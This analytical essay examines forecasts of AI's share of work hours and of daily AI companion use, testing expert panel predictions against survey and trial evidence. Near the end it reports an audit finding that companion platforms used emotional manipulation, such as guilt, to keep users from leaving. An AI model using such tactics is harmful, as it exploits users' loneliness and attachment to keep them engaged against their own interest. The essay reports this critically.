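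The median expert expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. For 2030, a quarter of the experts forecast 9 percent or less, a quarter forecast 30 percent or more, and the median member of the public forecast 10 percent.

### The baseline

Some reports describe the 18 percent forecast as a ninefold increase and others as a fourfold one, because they start from different baselines. The institute showed panelists a baseline of 2 percent, from an early version of the national survey's findings. A later version put the November 2024 share between 1.6 and 6.6 percent. Murphy and colleagues use the midpoint, 4.1 percent.

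| Date | Median expert's forecast | Measured share of work hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | | 4.1% (panelists saw 2%) |
| 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | | 6.3% |
| 2027 | 8% | |
| 2030 | 18% | |

The 2025 forecast looks too low because the experts worked from a baseline that was later revised upward. They expected the share to double within about a year, but it rose by only 39 percent. If they had seen the revised baseline, they would have predicted 6.1 percent by adding the same 2 points, or 8.2 percent by doubling it, and both figures are too high. The apparent underestimate therefore gives no reason to think that workers came to want AI more than the experts expected.

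The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the latest share, 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share will reach about 13 percent at the end of 2030 if it keeps gaining 2.2 points every year and a half, or about 23 percent if it keeps growing by the same proportion. The panel's 18 percent is halfway between these projections.

A single quarter is weak evidence, especially for a small group of workers. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in science occupations rose from 3.2 to 12.7 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1 percent. The date of the 5.7 percent figure is also uncertain. The certification company AI CERTs places it in August 2025, while others place it at the end of the year.

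The panel later came to expect AI to have a greater impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an April and May 2026 survey that repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040. On a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

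### Todd's count of the misses

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts, some made as a member of the panel, were mostly better than average but also tended to be too low.

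| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
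| Work assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

A count made in October is biased towards finding underestimates, because some measures may already have passed their forecasts for December, but nobody can yet be sure that a forecast was too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high. The bias hardly matters for FrontierMath, where the gap between forecast and result is very large.

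Todd attributes the low forecasts to two mistakes about how fast AI would improve, neither of which involves what people want. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd often forecast a result halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also did not appreciate that, on a steady trend, a test score may take as long to rise from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent.

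### Capability, price and access

The largest errors are in forecasts of capability, because people's preferences don't affect test scores. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a system reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

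Errors in revenue forecasts are harder to interpret. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was too optimistic about capability. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Yet the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's count, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Customers evidently paid more than the scenario predicted, for less capable systems. They may have wanted AI more than the scenario assumed, but employers may also have bought it for staff who had not asked for it, or one company may have won a larger share of the market than predicted.

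**Price** is hard to assess because estimates of how fast it has fallen differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests and found that it fell 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. They caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The earlier estimates that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites for two mathematics tests differ by a factor of more than seven.

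*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from what companies charge for AI models. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10 percent a year, and the price adjusted for quality fell by about 52 percent. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through a problem at length before answering and companies charge by the amount of text. The quality adjustment is sensitive to which tests go into it.

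A firm that needs last year's quality in bulk, for example to sort millions of documents, now pays far less for it, but a worker who gives the newest model a long task may not pay any less than before. Many workers use a free version or one their employer pays for, so a lower price would not directly affect them. Falling prices probably explain more of the growth in automated use than of the growth in the hours people work with AI assistance.

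**Access** depends largely on employers. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared AI adoption in Europe and the United States and found it closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. This is a correlation, and firms may encourage AI where it is most useful. Still, workers whose employers forbid AI may want to use it as much as other workers do.

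Whether a firm uses AI is also a poor guide to how many hours its people spend using it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, under 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

### What remains for preferences

Researchers have scored occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that these scores only partly explain who uses AI, which suggests that use depends on more than capability. According to an earlier summary of the study, the scores explain about half of the variation across workers. In 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Bick and colleagues add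 that some people adopt AI for more tasks than others who do similar work.

Besides preferences, the unexplained half includes the effects of employers' rules, training, knowledge of what AI can do and errors in the scores, so it can't be used as a measure of preferences. Still, it shows that what AI can do is not enough to predict how much people will use it.

The growth in use offers another clue. The share of work hours that AI assists is roughly the share of workers who use it multiplied by the share of their own hours in which they do. Dividing the FRED Blog's figures gives the second share:

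$$\text{2024: } 28.2\% \times 14.5\% = 4.1\%, \qquad \text{2026: } 39.2\% \times 16.1\% = 6.3\%.$$

The number of weekly users grew by 39 percent and use per user by about 11 percent, so about three-quarters of the growth in total use came from new users. A habit would show up mainly as heavier use by people who already had AI, so habit probably explains at most a quarter of the growth, and better systems could also explain that quarter. That limit would be too low if new users use AI lightly and pull down the average use per user. Following the same workers from year to year would settle this.

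Averages also hide a small group of very heavy users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. Nine percent said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of all hours saved. A model that assumes every worker uses AI the average amount would be inaccurate for almost all of them.

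### Unfavourable opinions and growing use

Americans have taken up AI while holding a low opinion of it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, only 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts.

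Use grew over the same period. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 45 percent of working-age adults used AI in August 2024 and about 55 percent did a year later. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. A Gallup survey in February 2026 found that half of employees used AI at work at least occasionally and that 65 percent felt positive about its effect on productivity (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*).

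These findings are compatible because the questions concern different things. Someone can think AI is bad for the country and good for writing reports. Refusing to use it would make her work take longer without slowing AI's development, and she may feel she has to use it if her colleagues do. Using it could even increase her fears, because she would see how much of her job it can do. Many people must both worry about AI and use it. If 64 percent of employees thought AI was developing too fast and 50 percent used it, at least 14 percent would be in both groups.

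Hostility to AI may affect how people use it more than whether they use it. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on surveys of resistance at work. Workers who sabotage AI might still count as users in a survey that asks only whether they opened the program.

For a forecast of use, a question is more helpful the closer it comes to a choice the respondent will actually face.

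| Survey question | What the answer helps to predict |
|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | Support for regulation, and perhaps votes |
| Would you use AI for your job? | Use by people who have already tried it |
| Did you use AI for work last week, and for how long? | Use over the next few months |
| How much would someone have to pay you to give it up for a month? | Whether present users will stay |

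The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert predicted American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up chatbots for a month in 2026. If progress is rapid, experts expect that average to be $1,500 in 2030. They noted that a minority of heavy users would dominate the average, and some thought new users would bring it down. These forecasts cover only people who already use chatbots, so they don't show how many others will start.

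### Whether people will keep preferring human work

Some forecasters expect a lasting market for human service and human-made work because people say they prefer it, but experiments on trust in algorithms have had mixed results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) seemed to support these forecasters. It found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. The algorithms were simple forecasting formulas, however, and the result did not hold generally. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

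More recent experiments vary the label and keep the work the same. The economist Martin Abel described one in *The Conversation* in 2025. Participants read the first half of a short story by ChatGPT. Half of them knew this, and the others believed a published author had written it. Those who knew rated the story as more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up as much payment and time to read the ending as the others did. Afterwards, almost 40 percent of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. A forecaster who relied on the ratings would have predicted a fall in demand that did not occur, though the experiment tested only one story and a small payment.

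AI labels can matter more when people are judging a person. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI for their work. This loss of trust might shrink once nearly everyone uses AI, as the stigma of remote work did.

Some of the preference for human work will probably last. If AI makes competent writing and pictures abundant, work that took a person months will be scarcer by comparison, and owning it could confer more status. A patient or client may want somebody who can lose a licence over a mistake. People also pay a regular hairdresser or a child's teacher partly for the relationship, which an equally skilled machine would not supply.

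The preference for human work seems most likely to fade where buyers treat "human" as a sign of quality. A buyer who avoids AI translations because the first ones she saw were bad will reconsider when she sees good ones, even if her preference for accurate translation stays the same. Accountability may not require a human employee either, since a company can accept liability for what its AI does. Children who grow up with AI tutors and assistants may not share their parents' reluctance to use AI.

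Even a permanent preference for human work does not guarantee a market for it. Suppose a customer will pay up to 30 dollars more for a human-written wedding speech than for an equally good AI one. If the AI speech costs 5 dollars, she will hire a writer who charges 30 dollars, but she will use AI if the writer charges 100. Her preference is the same in both cases. Similarly, shoppers who liked shops still bought online when it was cheaper.

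Researchers cannot tell which part of a preference for human service will last by showing people a label once. They could instead randomly assign customers to human or AI service for several months, then offer everyone both at different prices. If the extra amount the AI group would pay for a human fell towards zero, experience would have removed the preference. If it fell only for routine requests, forecasters should expect human service to survive for other requests.

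### Satisfaction that fades

Users could also grow so accustomed to better systems that they stop enjoying the improvement. In *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI* (2025), Venkat Ram Reddy Ganuthula, Krishna Kumar Balaraman and Nimish Vohra draw on the psychological idea that people tend to return to their earlier level of happiness after a change. They argue that because users soon come to expect whatever is new, satisfaction with AI rises only with the logarithm of its capability, so each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction. The paper is a perspective article, and it proposes this curve rather than estimating it from data on users.

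A simple model shows what adaptation would mean for demand. Suppose a user's satisfaction is the difference between what a system can do and what she expects of it, and her expectations rise each year by half of that difference. If capability rises by 10 points a year, her satisfaction settles at 20, and she gets no happier although the system keeps improving. If progress stops when capability is 100 and she expects 80, her satisfaction falls to 10 after a year and 5 after two. She still gets 100 points' worth of help, and would miss it badly if she lost it.

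Experts on the panel expect users to want far more money to give up AI if progress is rapid, but in most groups and scenarios the median forecast for worldwide life satisfaction rises only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040. Panelists based this on how little the average had moved in the past and on doubts that the gains would be widely shared, so their answers, which are forecasts rather than measurements, are not evidence of adaptation.

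Adaptation might help explain why the price of a completed task stopped falling while the price of a given test score fell sharply. Users who are used to the newest model may refuse last year's at a thirteenth of the price. They may also have moved on to harder tasks that the old model cannot do. Offering users both models for the same routine tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Falling satisfaction scores are a poor warning sign for forecasts of use unless people also start using the system less.

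### Checking the forecast of 18 percent

These checks apply to most adoption forecasts. Here they test the panel's median for work hours in 2030.

1. Confirm the measure and the baseline. The forecast concerns hours in which workers use AI, which is far below the share of workers who use it. The baseline is 4.1 percent, and the 2 percent that panelists saw is out of date.
2. Separate the number of users from use per user. If weekly users keep increasing at the recent rate, about two-thirds of workers will use AI at the end of 2030. At today's 16 percent of their hours, that makes about 11 percent of all hours. Even if every worker used it, the total would be only 16 percent.
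3. Write out the premise about people. To reach 18 percent with two-thirds of workers, users would have to want AI's help in about 27 percent of their hours.
4. Ask what could produce that rise without a change in preferences. Systems that handle longer tasks could do it, and so could employers who redesign jobs around AI. Cheaper tokens would do less for workers who don't pay for them.
5. Look for evidence from people before and after they use AI. A firm could give it to randomly chosen teams for a year, withdraw it for a month and see how much they want it back. General opinions about AI cannot replace this.
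6. Give the forecast as a range. It is about 11 percent if use per user stays fixed, 14 percent if it keeps growing at the recent rate, and 18 percent if it grows about twice as fast.
7. Decide now what would change the forecast. The panel expected 8 percent in 2027. If the total reaches that level only because more workers have started, while those who used AI in 2025 use it no more than before, the forecast for 2030 should move towards 11 percent.

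## Forecasting the use of AI companions

Survey estimates of AI companion use range from 2 percent of American adults to 72 percent of American teenagers. The figures differ mainly because researchers disagree about what a companion is and how often someone has to use one to be counted as a user. A forecaster has to settle both points first, since the number of people who have ever tried AI for company can keep rising while the number who use it daily falls.

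### What counts as a companion

Some researchers count only apps built for friendship or romance, such as Replika, as AI companions. Others count any AI system that people use for friendship, emotional support or company. The broader definition suits a forecast better, because most people who look to AI for company use a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used the broad definition to survey 2,028 British adults. They found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. Of these users, 68 percent had used general-purpose AI and 5 percent had used a system designed for companionship.

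*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a lower figure for the United States despite a looser definition. The center surveyed American adults online in May 2026, and 27 percent met the definition, having used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. One of the purposes was amusement, and two-thirds of the group had used AI for that. Only 20 percent of the group had used it for company when lonely and 9 percent for romantic chat, or about 5 and 2 percent of all adults online.

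The British figure may be higher because it covers a whole year. The respondents were also signing up for a month of conversations with AI, which may have attracted people who already had such conversations.

Surveys of young people find more use. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33 percent said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 72 percent had tried a companion, but only 13 percent used one daily (De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*).

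| Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British adults, 2025 | AI for company or support, in the past year | 33% |
| British adults, 2025 | The same, daily | 4% |
| American adults online, 2026 | AI for any of seven purposes, including amusement, in the past six months | 27% |
| American adults online, 2026 | AI for company when lonely, in the past six months | about 5% |
| American teenagers, 2025 | An AI companion, ever | 72% |
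| American teenagers, 2025 | An AI companion, daily | 13% |
| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 2026 | Having an AI companion | 33% |

The figures for adults and young people are both 33 percent only by coincidence. One comes from a question about what people had done in the past year, and the other from a question about whether they had a companion.

### The experts' forecast

The panel of experts who forecast work hours also forecast daily use of AI for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 15 percent of American adults to report such use in 2030 and 30 percent in 2040, up from 6 percent in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds a forecast of 10 percent for 2027, apparently from the same panel, and reports that the public expected 20 percent in 2040. These additional figures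 need checking, because the index also gives the experts' forecast for work hours in 2030 as 80 percent instead of 18.

The American survey of 2026 provides a rough check on the panel's baseline of 6 percent. Only 36 percent of the people it classed as companion users talked to a chatbot every day for any purpose. These daily users made up about 10 percent of adults online, so the share who used AI for company every day must have been lower. The baseline is therefore plausible, but for the 2027 forecast to come true, nearly all of that 10 percent would have to seek company or support from AI every day, or there would have to be many new users.

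The forecast would put adults' daily use in 2030 slightly above the level American teenagers reported in 2025. Those teenagers will be adults by then, but will make up only about 8 percent of the adult population. If 13 percent of them still use a companion daily, they will contribute about 1 percentage point to the adult rate. Nearly all the growth would have to come from people who were already adults in 2025, so the forecast depends on how adults respond to using AI for company.

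### Whether companions relieve loneliness

People who had never used an AI companion might have avoided one because they thought it would not help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of such expectations. Participants predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel after 15 minutes with a chatbot, then talked to it. Their predictions averaged 43.6 on a 100-point scale, but the ratings they gave afterwards averaged 34.5.

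Participants made a similar mistake about YouTube, expecting 45.1 and reporting 36.8, so they may have underestimated several ways of spending time alone, not just AI. Those who talked to another person predicted their feelings fairly accurately. The chatbot group had only 54 people after the researchers excluded about half of all recruits, most of them for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The result was the same with those people included.

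In a second experiment, in April 2024, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each conversation, while a separate group had predicted a fall of 4.4. This gap was much smaller than in 2023. It was not significant on any single day, but it was when the researchers pooled the seven days as though each answer came from a different person. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have expected more of chatbots by 2024 because ChatGPT had become popular. If so, better information corrected much of the error before most people had used a companion.

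Later studies disagree about whether the relief lasts. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion felt better and less lonely than those who did not. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen student did. But the students had briefly met their human partners in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

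The strongest evidence against lasting relief from loneliness is an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. They also spent more time socializing, partly because they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the study provides little evidence about people who use it for company, but it suggests that AI can replace contact with people even when users aren't looking for a friend.

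Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness for an hour without making someone less lonely over a month. The brief relief might encourage daily use, because the loneliness returns and the companion is always available. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that people will stop using companions if the lasting benefits are small.

### What people choose after talking to an AI

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how talking to an AI affects whom people want to talk to next. In the first of four studies, 250 people recalled an emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Two experiments with about 850 people each added a five-minute text conversation. The researchers assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and told them which kind of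 partner they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

Before the conversation, most people chose the AI. Participants generally expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental. Those who chose the AI expected it to be nearly as supportive as a human and much less likely to judge them. Those who chose a human expected a person to be much more supportive than the AI and no more judgmental.

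Getting the partner they had chosen affected people's ratings only when they talked to an AI. People who wanted an AI and got one rated their conversation higher than people who talked to a human rated theirs. People who wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but their other ratings were no higher. An automated analysis found that the AI's replies to both groups were equally empathetic, so the difference probably came from what people wanted or expected.

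Afterwards, 70.1 percent of people who had talked to an AI chose AI for their next emotional experience, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human stranger. The counts that Shi and colleagues give for each group suggest an explanation for this gap other than five minutes with an AI making people want AI much more.

| Partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time | Change |
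|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap arose because people who had talked to a human became less interested in AI, perhaps partly because they found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. The study had no group that talked to nobody, and the question's wording changed from "another participant" before the conversation to "a human stranger" afterwards. If the new wording alone made everyone more or less interested in AI, the two changes in the table are misleading, although the difference between them still shows that the partner mattered.

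In the fourth study, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI to have 981 participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a human.

| Topic of conversation | Chose AI: start | Chose AI: end | Chose a human: start | Chose a human: end |
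|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Subtracting the change in the non-personal group from the change in the personal group gives the effect of the topic:

$$(43.2 - 31.6) - (19.0 - 20.2) = 12.8 \text{ points.}$$

This estimate has several weaknesses. The personal group was already 11.4 points more willing to choose AI at the start, a gap that chance would rarely produce between random groups of about 330 people. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who stayed may have differed between groups. Shi and colleagues still found a clear effect after adjusting for people's initial choice, but that cannot correct for every difference between the groups. They also measured only what people said they would choose, so the study does not show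 whom they later turned to.

Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without it. A month of non-personal conversations had almost no effect on people's preferences, which suggests that exposure to AI is not enough to change them. Forecasters should therefore not expect everyone who uses AI at work to start confiding in it. But the preferences of people who could talk about anything changed nearly as much as those of people given personal topics, so many users may begin to confide in AI without planning to.

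*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports other results of the same trial, so a reviewer who treated the two papers as separate evidence would count the same participants twice.

### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

A person can enjoy something less over time yet feel more drawn to it. Psychologists call the pleasure "liking" and the drive to repeat the experience "wanting". Kirk and colleagues measured both in a four-week trial, using versions of the language model Llama that differed in how much their replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

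The researchers changed the model's internal activity directly rather than giving it written instructions. They found a pattern in that activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotion and showing interest in the user, and added or subtracted it in fixed amounts. This produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to either emotional topics or political debates. Participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation.

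In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. People considered both versions equally helpful throughout.

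Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, the researchers asked people how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the AI. At the end, those who had used a warm version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher than those who had used a cold one. Discussing emotional topics raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with discussing political ones.

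Kirk and colleagues found that people who used a warm version of an AI for a month had no better mental health or social lives than people who used a cold one. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

The researchers then calculated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

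| | Wanted it more | Wanted it less |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less is a less alarming figure than it may sound, because it counts anyone whose ratings moved in those directions, however slightly, including users of the cold versions. If everyone's ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of people would have fallen into each of the four combinations of wanting the AI more or less and liking it more or less. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones produced about one additional person with this pattern for every 23 users. The difference was one in 11 when warm versions with emotional topics were compared with cold versions with political topics.

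The measure of wanting is also problematic because most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. They may have been sad about the ending without having wanted the AI more each week. A separate test gives some support for attachment. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Although saying goodbye took unpaid time, 44 percent did so, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had used the AI only once. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

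A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. Shi and colleagues asked participants immediately after a five-minute conversation, so the large difference they found may also have been temporary. The month-long trials are a better basis for forecasting, although participants in both were paid to talk to an AI, and neither trial showed how many would have continued for free.

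Engagement, attachment and future demand were all highest with a moderately warm version of the AI, not the warmest. The typical AI model of 2025 was slightly less warm than that, and models had been getting warmer each year. A forecaster who assumes that more warmth always means more use could be wrong even about the first conversation.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly withdrawing a model people depended on was a mistake.

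OpenAI had treated the two models as versions of one product, with the newer one able to do more. Most software companies think about upgrades this way, and it works when users care mainly about what the software can do. But some users had come to care about GPT-4o itself. OpenAI could see how often people used it, but could not tell from that whether they would accept a replacement.

The company had at least one precedent. In 2023, Replika users reacted with grief when its developer removed erotic roleplay. De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts about the two changes. Both changes led to more negative posts, but Replika users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense that they had lost someone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its return.

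The Reddit posts don't show how many people felt this strongly. In related surveys, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the companion users in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Twenty-four percent, or about 6 percent of adults online, said they would miss it a lot, and 36 percent said they would not miss it at all. OpenAI probably misjudged only a minority of people, but a minority that size could still include millions.

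### A forecast range for 2030

These results can be turned into a rough forecast of how many American adults will use AI daily for company or support. Let $G$ be growth in the number of people who turn to AI for this at all, $n$ the share of daily use that disappears as novelty fades, and $a$ the share that growing attachment adds. Starting from the panel's 6 percent in 2025, the forecast is

$$6\% \times G \times (1 - n + a).$$

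Suppose the number of people who turn to AI for company doubles by 2030, roughly in line with the earlier projection for AI users at work. If preferences stay fixed, $n$ and $a$ are both zero and daily use reaches 12 percent. Every version of the forecast assumes the same growth, so any difference from 12 percent comes from changing preferences.

The month-long trials offer some guidance on the other two terms, novelty and attachment. The warm versions lost 62 percent of their advantage in engagement. If a third of daily use depends on this appeal, fading novelty removes about 20 percent of daily use. The low case below assumes half, and the high case a sixth. For attachment, Shi and colleagues found a difference of 12.8 points, about 40 percent of the 31.6 percent who chose AI at the start. The low case assumes that this change in stated preferences has no effect on what people do, and the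 high case assumes that longer use doubles the change.

| Version | Novelty lost ($n$) | Attachment gained ($a$) | Adults using AI daily for company in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Changing, low | 0.3 | 0 | 8% |
| Changing, central | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Changing, high | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20% |

The panel's 15 percent is close to the central case, but the match is weak support because the central case relies on a guess that the number of people who turn to AI for company will double. If that number rises by only half, every figure in the last column falls by a quarter. The panel's forecast could also come true without any change in preferences if the number grew two and a half times.

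The calculation assumes that the users of 2025 were newcomers, for whom the novelty of AI companions had not yet faded and attachment had not yet formed. This is only partly true, because 17 percent of companion users in the 2026 American survey had used AI this way for at least three years. The calculation may also subtract some of the effect of novelty twice, because Shi and colleagues' participants had already used ChatGPT for a month when they gave their final answers. The range is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

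Novelty and attachment need separate terms because they may work at different speeds. Suppose a group of new users starts with daily use of 100. Fading novelty will eventually remove 20, with 62 percent of the remaining loss happening each month. Attachment will eventually add 40, but daily routines change slowly, so only 20 percent of the remaining gain arrives each month. After $t$ months, use is

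$$100 - 20(1 - 0.38^t) + 40(1 - 0.8^t).$$

Use falls to 96 after one month, returns to 101 after three and reaches 117 after a year. A company that looked only at the first month would conclude that people were losing interest. If it fitted a model with a single habit term to that month, it would predict a lasting decline, because a single term cannot fall and then rise.

Companies can also increase daily use without making anyone like or want a companion more. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. In an experiment, these tactics kept people talking longer. A rise in use after a company adopted them would be poor evidence of attachment, and a law against them could lower use even if people's preferences stayed the same.

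### What a survey of non-users would have missed

If a forecaster had asked 1,000 people like those in Shi and colleagues' personal-topic group whether they would choose AI for talking about personal issues, about 316 would have said yes. After a month of personal conversations, about 432 would have said yes. In the comparison group, the number saying yes fell by 12 per 1,000, so the conversations account for about 128 people whom the first survey would have counted as uninterested.

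The true gap for people new to AI could be larger or smaller. In that trial, 71 percent of participants had never used a companion chatbot, but nearly half already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. People with no experience of AI might have started with less interest and had more room to change, or they might have disliked it and stopped using it.

The wording of the question could have caused a much bigger forecasting error than the change in preferences. When Shi and colleagues offered a choice between an AI and another participant, about 68 percent chose the AI. At the start of the 28-day trial, participants were not told that the human would be a stranger, and they could choose more than one answer. In that case, 25 percent chose AI and 82 percent chose a human. A forecaster who used the first question would have measured how people feel about confiding in strangers, but most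 people's real alternative to an AI is a friend, a relative or nobody.

Non-users also cannot report wanting, because they have never had a companion to miss. They can guess how much they would enjoy one, and a short demonstration would improve that guess. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, enjoyment of the warm versions was highest at the start, when attachment was lowest. A demonstration would have led people to overestimate how engaging they would find these versions a month later, and it would not have helped them predict how they would feel when the conversations stopped.

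Interviewing existing users would have produced a different error, since they had chosen to use AI for company. Even among these users, 59 percent would rather talk to friends and family, and only 11 percent would rather talk to AI. People who prefer friends may still use AI heavily, because friends are not always available late at night.

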